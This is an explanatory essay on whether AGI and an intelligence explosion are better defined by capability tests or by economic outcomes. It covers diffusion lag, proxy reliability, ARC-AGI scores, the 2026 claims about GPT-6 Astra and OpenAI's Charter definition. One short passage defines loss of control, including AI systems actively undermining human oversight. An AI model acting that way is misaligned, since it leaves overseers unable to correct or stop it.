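# Defining AGI and an Intelligence Explosion by Economic Outcomes: Profit, Wages and GDP Growth as Tests

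## Capability, use and economic effect

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do the full range of what people can do with their minds. The term caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among computer scientists who felt that their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess, as Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* Its exact meaning is still unsettled. Most definitions are capability definitions, which describe what a system can do. *AGI*, an overview by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, gives the common version, a system that matches or exceeds people across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. Other definitions use economic criteria, which are tests in terms of money, jobs, wages or output. METR mentions two of these, $100 billion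 in profits and world GDP growth of 10% a year.

Tests of capability and tests of economic effect can give opposite results for the same few months. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive announced that AGI had arrived (Revell, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026). Two months later, US unemployment was 4%, its lowest since January 2025 (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%*, 2026). Real GDP, which is economic output adjusted for price changes, grew at annual rates of 2.1% and 2.2% in the first two quarters of 2026 and 4.3% in the third (Zahn, *US economy grew more in 3rd quarter than previously estimated*). The third-quarter figure is high, but quarterly growth varies widely, and the Federal Reserve's September forecast for all of 2026 was 2.3%, compared with 2.1% in 2025 (MFD.RU, *ВВП США в III квартале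 вырос на 4.3%*, 2026).

Someone who defines AGI by capability would have to test Astra before agreeing or disagreeing with Nvidia's chief, while someone who is waiting for 10% growth can disagree without examining the model. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, accepts that the abilities of AI agents have risen exponentially and that the broader economy seems "almost remarkably unchanged".

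### The chain from capability to GDP

Several steps separate a system's ability to do a task from a change in economic statistics. Someone has to offer the system for real work in a way that is legal and compatible with customers' computers, and firms have to use it. If enough firms do, the prices of what it helps to make will tend to fall, and the pay of the people who used to make those things will change. The combined effect appears last, in GDP.

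| Link | What one would measure there | Definitions that rest on it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Success on tests and sample tasks | Capability definitions |
| Deployment | Whether anyone offers the system for real work | Hardly any |
| Use by firms | Adoption, spending on AI, AI companies' profits | A profit threshold |
| Prices and wages | Costs, pay, jobs | Replaced wages |
| GDP | Total output and its growth | 10% growth, or the doubling time of world output |

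OpenAI's own definition of AGI combines capability with economics, because it requires outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", and which work is valuable depends on prices.

Each link can delay the ones after it. The delay at the deployment stage varies widely by field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release, whereas medical systems that match human diagnosticians in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training.

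Firms have used AI less than the talk about it suggests. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) counted a firm as a deep adopter only if AI performed tasks inside its business processes. Deep adoption rose from 1% in 2022 to 5.7% in 2025, and two-thirds of the 2025 adopters were technology companies. The study found no significant association between adoption and revenue per employee. However, its data end before the models of 2026, and revenue per employee is a crude measure (a firm that passes its savings on to customers will show little gain). The result is therefore better evidence of how slowly AI use translated into economic gains up to 2025 than of what AI can do for a firm now.

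People can also use AI without benefiting from it. In a 2023 experiment that *Position* (2026) recounts, people who used AI on tasks beyond its abilities were 19 percentage points less likely to be accurate than people who worked without it. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), which asks whether AI stocks are in a bubble, warns against assuming that each step leads to the next: "exposure is not adoption, adoption is not productivity". It adds that a company's shareholders do not necessarily capture the productivity gains, which matters for any definition based on profit.

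Prices and wages are harder to reason about, because they depend on what everyone else does. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, work through a toy economy of fourteen people: six coders, six writers and two coordinators. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer the reverse. A firm's competence L is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills,

L = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing),

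a formula that punishes the weaker skill. A coder alone gets 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 on both skills and gets 5. Now add an AI that only matches the average person working alone, in both competence and the ability to coordinate, and let firms run as many copies as they like at a fixed computing cost. Imas and his co-authors call this minimal AGI.

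All fourteen people keep their jobs, since mixed human teams still beat the AI. But the copies expand supply and push the price of output down to what an AI firm needs to cover its costs, and with it goes much of the premium that people earned for being scarce. Coders' and writers' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90, about 30%, and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30. The numbers are illustrations and the authors say firmly that they are not forecasts. Still, the case is useful. In this economy a capability definition at the level of an average person returns yes, a count of lost jobs returns nothing, and a wage measure moves. (Actual US hourly pay rose 3% in the year to November 2026, which the Los Angeles Times notes was the smallest gain in almost six years. A slowdown like that has many possible causes, and one figure cannot separate them.)

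The economic effect of a capability depends on demand. The economist Robin Hanson, in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that a nation could not get rich by training its people in mathematics and selling mathematical consulting to the world, because the world wants too little of it. For the same reason, an AI could be superb at something and add little to economic output.

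GDP can also rise before AI does any work, because companies' spending on data centers counts as investment. Zahn says this spending helped lift US growth in recent quarters. Imported chips also count as investment, but the GDP formula then subtracts them as imports.

### Diffusion lag

The time between a technology being able to do something and its being in wide enough use to show in economic statistics is the diffusion lag. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a model of rapid AI adoption, treats it as a quantity of its own. The model starts from the share of tasks that AI could do, then multiplies it by the fraction of those tasks that firms have actually handed over. That fraction follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which in its standard form is

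d(t) = D / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where D is the most that firms will ever hand over, k is the speed of adoption and t₀ is the moment when adoption is fastest. D can stay below 1 for good, because checking the AI's work, liability and the cost of fitting it into existing systems make some automation not worth the trouble.

As a hypothetical example, suppose AI can do 60% of all tasks from the start and never improves, and that D is 0.8, k is 0.5 a year and t₀ is six years. Firms would then have automated about 2% of tasks at the start, 24% after six years and 46% after twelve. Someone who saw only the economic data would think that AI had kept improving for more than a decade.

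Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The usual explanation, which *The Agentic Economy* (2026) takes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, is that firms adopting a new general-purpose technology must first redesign processes, reorganize work and build up assets that do not appear in the accounts, such as know-how. Until they have done so, their productivity may look weak. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of companies that use ChatGPT's enterprise version, also treats adoption as the beginning of this work.

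*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lays out two opposing positions on whether AGI would be adopted as slowly as earlier technologies. On the slow view, regulators, liability, office habits and missing infrastructure delay adoption however capable the system is. Electricity, for example, took decades to produce measurable productivity gains. On the fast view, a sufficiently capable system, unlike electricity, could learn on the job, adapt to each workplace and solve its own deployment problems.

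The evidence so far cannot settle this, because the fast view concerns only systems more capable than those observed to date. That makes an economic criterion harder to use, since the lag between capability and economic effect is of unknown length and may shrink just when the criterion matters most.

### What else the measures might stand in for

AGI is one thing that people hope to detect with economic figures. There are two others.

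An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that capability rises faster and faster. AI systems write code, design experiments and find better training methods, and the systems that result are better at this research. Hanson uses an older slang term, to "foom", for a sudden version of this recursive self-improvement. The end point people usually have in mind is superintelligence, which METR describes as AI more capable at intellectual tasks than every skilled human. This definition concerns only capability, though some authors instead define an intelligence explosion by its economic effect, measured by how fast world output doubles.

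Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. METR's overview includes a passive form, in which people gradually give up oversight, and an active form, in which the systems undermine it. Control here means the practical ability to notice that a system is doing harm, decide to change it or shut it down, and succeed. The definition does not involve money, jobs or output.

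### When one measure can stand in for another

A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of the one they care about. Economic growth may be a proxy for AGI, as a thermometer reading is for an infection. The proxy is useful only while the two change together, and there are four ways to check whether they do.

A good proxy gives few false alarms, meaning cases where the criterion is met but what it stands for is absent. US growth above an annual rate of 3.9% in any quarter, for example, would be a bad criterion for AGI. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows that growth reached 4% in the second quarter of 2025, fell to 0.2% by the fourth and was back at 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, so this criterion would count AGI as present, then absent, then present again.

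The problem is worse when AGI is unlikely to arrive in a given year. Suppose a better test is positive in 90% of the years when AGI arrives and in 5% of the years when it doesn't. If the chance of arrival in a given year is 2%, the probability of AGI after a positive result is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.049), or about 27%. If the chance is 20%, that probability is about 82%. How much to trust a proxy therefore depends partly on how likely one thought AGI was beforehand.

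The criterion should also give few misses, where what it tests for is present but the criterion is not met. The fourteen-person economy contains a miss, since it has both minimal AGI and full employment. The unemployment rate can also miss job losses because it counts people without jobs only if they are looking for work. In November 2026 US employers cut 6,000 jobs and the rate still fell, as 178,000 people left the workforce. The Los Angeles Times cites retirements and the immigration crackdown as reasons fewer people are competing for work, but workers who lost their jobs to AI and gave up looking would also go uncounted.

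An economic indicator of AGI has to move at the right time. Statisticians need time to compile the data, which adds to the diffusion lag. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) came out on November 25 for a quarter that ended in September, and it revised growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. An indicator can also move too early, because investors who expect AGI may raise spending and share prices years before it arrives, if it arrives at all.

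A test should also be hard to game. People game a test when they have a stake in the result and deliberately change the measure without changing what it is meant to track, whereas a false alarm can happen by chance. Developers can train a model to a benchmark, and companies have some freedom over which year they book costs in, but a single firm would struggle to move a large country's GDP.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) proposes checking every definition of AGI for who wrote it, who gains from it, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can verify it and who may revise it. The paper argues that having a stake in a definition does not make its author wrong, but does make the author less fit to set a public standard. This check applies to the announcement of September 2026. The post credited Nvidia's own hardware, which Free Press Journal's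 *'AGI Has Arrived'* put at more than 100,000 systems. TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares 'AGI has arrived'* treated the post as a sales pitch.

### What a definition is for

How much each kind of failure matters depends on the job. People ask at least four jobs of a definition of AGI.

Economic tests are useful for forecasting, which needs questions that will one day have a clear answer. Small changes of wording matter a lot. Aguilera Briones cites a survey in which experts gave a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They did not reach even odds until 2116 for the full automation of labor, which sounds like nearly the same thing. The delay in economic data does little harm in forecasting, because a forecast about GDP can be scored once the revised figures are published.

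Another use of a definition is to trigger a contract, as when two companies agree that their rights will change once AGI exists. The companies then have opposite interests in whether AGI has been reached, possibly with billions of dollars at stake, so the most important requirements are that the criterion be hard to game and give a number that a court could check. A criterion could meet both requirements and still be only loosely related to intelligence.

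Governments want definitions to guide policy, and for this purpose the economic outcome may itself be what they care about. RAND's *Infinite Potential*, which reports on 26 scenario games about AI-driven crises, recommends emergency fiscal tools that legislators authorize in advance and that take effect when job displacement crosses a threshold. If the purpose is to support people who have lost their work, the relevant measure is job losses, whether or not the system that replaced them qualifies as AGI.

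The fourth job is warning of danger. A warning has to come in time to act on, so missed or late warnings do far more harm than a few false alarms. RAND's displacement threshold might release money to laid-off workers at about the right time, but it might not warn of a loss of control if that could happen while most people are still employed.

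## Definitions by capability and why some people distrust them

Most capability definitions compare a machine with people, but one of the earliest does not mention people at all. In 2007 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, starts his survey of definitions from that phrase. An environment can be anything that takes in an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. Legg and Hutter's formula adds up the agent's success in every environment that a computer could simulate:

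Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more. Suppose there were only three environments, with descriptions of one, two and three bits and weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that earns the full reward in the third environment and nothing in the others would score 0.125, while a generalist that earns half the possible reward in all three would score about 0.44.

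Nobody can work out this sum for a real system, because no program can compute K for every environment. The definition also sets no threshold for AGI. For these reasons, it has not been used to decide whether any named model is AGI. Its influence has come through later definitions that people can apply.

### Definitions that people can apply

Legg returned to the problem in 2023 with colleagues at Google DeepMind. *Levels of AGI* rates systems by how many kinds of task they can do and how well they do them compared with people who have the relevant skill. An "emerging" system is roughly as good as an unskilled adult. A "competent" system matches the median skilled adult, an "expert" system the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A general system has to reach its level across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including planning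 and judging its own work. The paper rates autonomy separately, so a system that only responds to prompts could still rank high.

DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" put ChatGPT and other leading language models of 2023 at "emerging AGI". Todd reports that the 2025 update still placed no system at "competent". These placements were judgments rather than test results. As Aguilera Briones points out, the paper describes what a good set of tests would need but does not supply one.

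In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities, including reasoning, memory and perception, from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists built from the results of many kinds of test. They adapt human tests for each ability and give each 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 was close to human level in knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics but far behind in speed, memory, vision and hearing.

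A high total score can be misleading. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in long-term memory storage would score 90%, even though it could not retain anything it learned on the job. Todd doubts that even 100% would be enough, because some abilities are hard to test.

François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for. He rejects performance as the measure because a system can become good at almost anything with enough practice. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmarks, applies the same idea to AGI, which it defines in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

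The first two ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of visual puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games that come with no instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and even the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level, the score is

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1, and later levels carry more weight. A system that needs twice as many actions as the human reference gets 25% for that level. At launch, the reference was the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. Only moves that change the game count as actions. Between moves a model can reason for as long as it likes at no cost to its score, so the benchmark measures economy of experience and ignores economy of computing.

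When OpenAI's o3 did very well on the first ARC-AGI benchmark in December 2024, some people asked whether it was AGI. Chollet said no, according to Fortune (2024), because o3 still could not solve a fair number of simple tasks.

### One claim under several definitions

Aguilera Briones checked one claim against each family of definitions. The claim was that current generative AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. This claim combines arguments that people made from 2023 to 2025, and the evidence comes from 2024 and 2025.

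| What the definition counts | Is it AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes, if one accepts the choice of tasks | The systems beat educated adults on those tasks |
| Replacement of human labor | Undecided | It would take evidence that AI had replaced labor broadly |
| Position on DeepMind's levels | No | The systems were at "emerging" |
| Profile of human abilities | No | Serious gaps, especially in long-term memory |
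| Efficiency at learning new skills | No | The best entry in a 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| None, because intelligence depends on values | No verdict | This view rejects a yes-or-no threshold |

Two of these families can both compare AI with "a well-educated adult" and mean different things. Someone who counts tasks asks whether the AI beats that adult at a chosen set of tasks, while someone who uses the psychologists' profile asks whether the AI matches the adult in every broad ability, including those where the AI is weakest. Aguilera Briones argues that the claim is persuasive largely because of this ambiguity, since people who make it invoke a standard that sounds demanding and then apply an easy one.

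A defender of the claim can answer that the demanding definitions require too much, because a system that does most of what an educated adult is paid to do shouldn't also need an adult's kind of memory to qualify. According to the paper, this is a fair argument about which definition people should adopt, as long as they make it openly.

The exercise is limited because one person chose the definitions, grouped them, wrote the claim and gave the verdicts. At least one row is also out of date. The 24% came from a competition for small open-source systems, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner of the same competition reached 91.25%. Among commercial models, ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. The verdict in that row might still be no, but it would need a different reason. The general finding is safer because it requires only that the definitions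 count different things.

### The claims of 2026

Several prominent people in the field announced in 2026 that AGI had arrived, but they were using different definitions. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* mentioned two of them in April, the physicist who coined the term and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Huang meant an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He added that the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia was zero. His criterion for AGI is economic, and it is modest because a single lucky product would meet it.

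Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told an interviewer at about the same time that he was "70 to 80% there". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that at the September 3 press briefing for GPT-6 Astra, Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

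As his reasons, Brockman cited the century-old mathematical problems that models were solving and the models' uses in the economy and in private life, but he gave no threshold. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that Brockman had once expected AGI to come in one big moment and now thought it had come in bits and pieces. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) relays that exchange in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and concludes that the term is now marketing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had come close to agreeing a few days earlier when he called AGI "a very poorly defined term" at best, according to a Guardian report that appears in Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era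 of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*.

A claim that Astra is AGI is hard to refute if it sets no threshold for AGI. Astra came close to a perfect score in one of two setups on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize, which runs the test, called the results a major milestone but wrote that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. Unlike most of life, the test's games have fixed rules and a definite goal.

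Todd wrote his case against such claims before Astra, when GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were current. He argues that although models can do many things a randomly selected person cannot, employers hire specialists, so an AI that could replace workers would have to match skilled people across most kinds of task. He then lists things that almost everybody did better than the models of the time, including managing a project that lasts more than a couple of days, dealing with a person who is trying to cheat them, learning from experience over more than about a week, and knowing how confident to be in an answer.

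Some of Todd's examples are out of date. He wrote that frontier models could not beat children at Pokémon, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed by July. He also said that models often failed at simple web navigation, but Brockman says Astra often does this at superhuman speed. Todd's list describes models as of early 2026, and anyone making the same argument now would need a new list. His comparison with skilled people does not depend on the examples and is the stronger part of his case.

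Todd also considers the argument that the raw intelligence for AGI already exists and only needs the right scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and memory. He doubts this, and adds that even if it were true, AGI would not exist until someone built the scaffolding. A reader commented under the essay that "human level" also depends on which tools people are allowed, since they are far better at mathematics with pencil and paper than without, and better still with specialized software.

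Todd also resists the label because of how people may react to it. If they hear that AGI has arrived and see little change around them, they may conclude that AGI was never a big deal, and he wants them to be ready for systems that could speed up growth enormously or take power from people. This is a reason to be careful with the label, but it isn't evidence of what any model can do. Someone who thinks Astra is AGI could answer that the economy looks ordinary because of diffusion lag.

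### High scores and ordinary usefulness

People lose patience with capability tests partly because the economy has stayed calm and partly because scores have risen so fast. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, people could solve all of its games, while the best of the leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the official setup. Results since then depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

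| Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapter for OpenAI's models also preserves their hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. With the standard harness, Gemini 4 Argon is about 20 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra. With adapters, the gap is less than three points, and Claude Fable 5.2 drops from first place among the four models to third.

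Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* cites researchers who attributed Astra's record score to heavy prompt optimization. That criticism of the adapter seems too harsh, since ARC Prize describes it as containing nothing about the puzzles and only letting the model keep its own earlier thoughts. The Decoder gives an example of real tailoring, in which Claude Opus 4.6 used a harness that researchers had written by hand for one known game. It scored 97.1% on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one. Still, ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which none of these models has done.

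A model can get a perfect score without becoming more useful. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra had become more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and he mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5, though this is one person's experience. Brockman was much more optimistic. R&D World quotes him as saying earlier in 2026 that new releases had taken AI from doing about 20% of a person's tasks to about 80%, but he was describing products that his company sells.

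A benchmark can also cover only one stage of a job. After code is written, for example, someone still has to review it, test it and decide whether it is worth releasing, so a large gain in writing code can lead to only a small gain in released software.

Doubts like these lead some people to prefer economic tests. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "benchmark hacking", and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to depend more on slow adoption than on test scores. Customers' spending and GDP growth are also harder to game than benchmark scores.

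### The case for better tests

If benchmark scores overstate what a model can do, a more realistic test can correct them without using prices or wages. Testers could give models real work and have people who know that work grade the results. Economic figures are less useful for finding the cause of a problem. If a firm adopts AI and releases hardly any more software than before, the AI may be writing poor code, or human reviewers may be unable to keep up with good code. An economic test would give the same result in both cases, so someone would have to look more closely at the system to tell which it was.

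Aguilera Briones points out that economic value is not a cognitive property. An AI can displace a worker because it is cheap, without matching the worker's mind, and it can match human thinking in areas where nobody pays for the result. Market tests therefore measure something different from benchmarks.

Todd proposes replacing the single word "AGI" with narrower capabilities that people can check one at a time. He borrows some from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its "Automated Coder", for example, could replace the entire software engineering staff of an AGI project. Such a milestone describes work, but a system meets it by being able to do that work, even if nobody lays off the engineers.

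A good objection to all this is that better tests do not stay better for long. Models went from under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 to 99.9% with an adapter in about six months, and the foundation is already developing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. Scores on each new version also can't be compared with earlier ones. A skeptic may suspect that the examiners will keep making the tests harder forever, whereas 10% growth will mean the same thing in ten years as it does now.

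ARC Prize can answer part of this. It warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a top score would not prove AGI, so it did not change the rules after seeing the result. It says it aims to measure the remaining gap between AI and AGI, which means replacing tests once they are solved. Chollet had also said in the spring that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress toward AGI. That rise came within months, long before anything comparable appeared in GDP, which supports using capability tests as a warning.

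The answer is weaker on when to stop testing, because a series that ends only when its designers run out of ideas for tests cannot show when AGI arrived until well afterward. ARC-AGI-4 will aim at tasks that require new ideas. Many ordinary people might do badly at those, and then failing the test would no longer show that an AI is less general than humans.

Tests based on real work avoid that problem because people demonstrably do the work. But they are slow and expensive to grade, and someone has to choose which work to include. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark for AI agents, uses freelance projects that clients had paid for. OpenAI's definition uses economic value as the criterion.

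## AGI as "most economically valuable work"

OpenAI's Charter, a short statement of the company's principles from spring 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Jack Clark (2018), then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, told a US House subcommittee on April 18 that OpenAI had recently published the Charter. His testimony, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, also lists among OpenAI's achievements a system that could beat human champions at the video game Dota 2, but a definition based on paid work leaves out almost all feats of that kind.

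OpenAI has kept the wording, although the principles Sam Altman published in April 2026 put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). In OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI*, however, the same mission sentence describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans" and does not mention work or value. The two definitions could cover different systems. A program smarter than most people could still need someone to prompt it at every step, and so fail the Charter's first condition.

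### What each phrase leaves open

The Charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous" but sets no threshold for autonomy. The phrase could mean finishing an hour's task without help, or holding a job for a year with no more supervision than a new employee gets. DeepMind rates autonomy separately from ability in its levels, but under the Charter, whether a system counts as AGI depends partly on where that threshold is set.

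Whether a model "outperforms" people can depend on how long both are given to work. Imas and colleagues cite tests of research engineering in which models scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but half as high on projects of 32 to 48 hours. Those models are now old, and newer ones can work for much longer. But the time allowed still affects the result for any model whose lead shrinks as the work gets longer.

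Aguilera Briones lists three things that a phrase like "better than the average human" leaves unspecified: the people, the tasks, and the conditions of access and effort. The Charter leaves all three unspecified too. "Humans" could mean typical adults, people who do the job for a living, or the best in the profession. The Charter also doesn't mention cost, which an employer would probably ask about first.

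"Most" presumably means more than half, but that could be more than half of all tasks, jobs, hours or pay. The choice matters if, for example, an economy has three programmers who earn $200,000 each and seven care workers who earn $40,000 each. An AI that outperforms every programmer but no care worker can do 30% of the jobs, which carry 68% of the pay. The words "economically valuable" suggest counting by pay, in which case this AI counts as AGI even though it can't do the jobs of seven in ten workers.

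On the simplest reading, "economically valuable work" is work that somebody pays for. Childcare counts when a nanny is paid to do it, but not when a parent does it unpaid. Proving a famous conjecture counts for very little because few people buy proofs, even if we can learn a lot from the proof about the person or machine that found it.

### A capability claim with market weights

The definition is therefore a hybrid, and a formula makes the two parts easier to see. List every kind of work. Let v stand for the money that people pay for each kind, and let a be 1 if an autonomous AI outperforms people at it and 0 if not. Then the AI's share of economically valuable work is

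S = Σ(v × a) / Σv

and AGI exists when S is more than one half. Each a is a fact about a machine, which a tester could in principle establish in a laboratory. Each v is a price, and it depends on what everyone else in the economy wants and can do.

The Charter supports reading "outperform" as a claim about ability. In it, OpenAI promises to use any influence it gains over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, which makes sense only if AGI can exist before anyone deploys it. OpenAI also expects AI to have "broad societal impact before AGI", so impact alone can't be the test for AGI.

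Because the definition weights work by pay, a system can stop being AGI without changing. If the three programmers' pay falls from $200,000 to $80,000 each, the share of paid work at which the same AI outperforms people drops from 68% to 46%, and it no longer qualifies. Pay might well fall this way because an AI can write programs.

### Work that loses its value

The computer scientist Julian Togelius (2024) objects to this definition in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*. He argues that if machines outperform people at most valuable work, that work will become less valuable and people will mostly move on to something else. This has happened before. A thousand years ago, when most people farmed, a person could hardly have imagined a society with few farmers and many management consultants, software developers and rheumatologists.

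Suppose people spend 60% of their money on food that other people grow by hand. Machines then take over all the growing, and the price of food falls by 90%. If people eat as much as before and spend the savings on things that other people make, food now takes up 6% of their spending. Machines therefore do 60% of the economically valuable work if it is measured by spending before the price fell, but 6% if it is measured by spending afterwards.

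Statisticians who measure inflation face the same choice between pricing what people used to buy and pricing what they buy now. They publish the method they choose. OpenAI has not done this for its definition of AGI, and both choices give odd results.

If work is valued at the old prices, AGI could arrive too gradually for anybody to notice. The Charter refers to "systems" in the plural, so a driverless tractor, a warehouse robot and ten thousand office programs could together come to cover more than half of economically valuable work over fifty years of ordinary progress, even though none of them would be general.

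If work is valued at the new prices, AI's success can reduce its measured share of the economy. Farm machinery makes up a small share of today's economy, which could mislead someone from 1800 into thinking it had not mattered much. Similarly, if AI did everything that people now do at a computer, at almost no cost, most spending might move to work that needs human hands. AI's share of valuable work could then be well under half, even though it had transformed the world.

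Togelius goes further and calls it preposterous to claim that any technology would be better than us at work we invented in response to it. This part of the argument is weaker. It holds for tractors, which cannot learn new jobs, but a system that learned new work as quickly as people do, and more cheaply, could take the new jobs as they appeared. That ability is much of what people mean by "general". The Charter's definition can therefore still be met when work is valued at the new prices, but it is very demanding, because the AI has to stay ahead after people have moved to whatever they do best.

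The Charter doesn't specify which reading OpenAI intended, although the question was already under discussion. In the same testimony, Clark cited a McKinsey forecast that by 2030 AI could destroy between 400 and 800 million jobs and create between 555 and 890 million. After a change that large, "most work" would refer to a quite different set of jobs.

Togelius also objects that the definition is tied to a time and a culture. A language model sent far into the past, with a computer and a large battery, could not milk a cow or harvest wheat, and an economy of farmers can support only a few advisers. The model would be as clever as it is today but could do far less than half of the valuable work. I don't see how a defender of the Charter could deny this, but they could accept it, since the Charter is meant to guide a company through this century.

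Pascual Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, avoids the weights by replacing "most" with "all", which means the same thing at any prices. He defines AGI as making it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing power. This definition is much stricter, because a single paid job that machines can't do would rule out AGI. However, machines may not end up doing all the work they can do. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from supplementary work, which is not. In his model, as computing power expands, the economy automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people.

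4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, a blog post from October 2025, defends a looser version of the economic reading. It responds to the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who had compared general intelligence to phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed in and later dropped. The post largely accepts her criticism of general intelligence as a scientific concept, but argues that AGI can still describe a product. "Word processor" is not a scientific category, and paid writers still do some of the work of processing words, yet everyone knows what a word processor is, and it completely changed offices. AGI could likewise be a package that covers enough intellectual tasks for people to use it where they would once have hired someone.

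That is a sensible account of how buyers use words, but it is less useful to anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer. It also implicitly changes the definition, because a product counts as AGI only once people use it instead of hiring someone.

### Bans, costs and bodies

The difference between being able to do work and actually getting it shows up in a few awkward cases.

| Case | Under the Charter's wording | In a count of work that AI actually does |
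|---|---|---|
| An AI outperforms lawyers, but the law bars it from practicing | Legal work counts | Nothing |
| An AI does an accountant's job better, at three times the salary | Accounting counts, because the wording leaves out cost | Almost nothing |
| An AI does the job slightly worse, at a hundredth of the price | Accounting does not count | Perhaps most accounting |
| An AI outperforms clerks, but firms have not started using it | Clerical work counts | Nothing yet |

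The third case is the most troublesome for OpenAI's wording. Machines often win a market by being cheaper and slightly worse, and an AI could take over most paid work this way without outperforming anybody in quality. Letting "outperform" mean better value for money could repair the definition, but it would make the cost of computing part of the test, so a rise in electricity prices could delay AGI.

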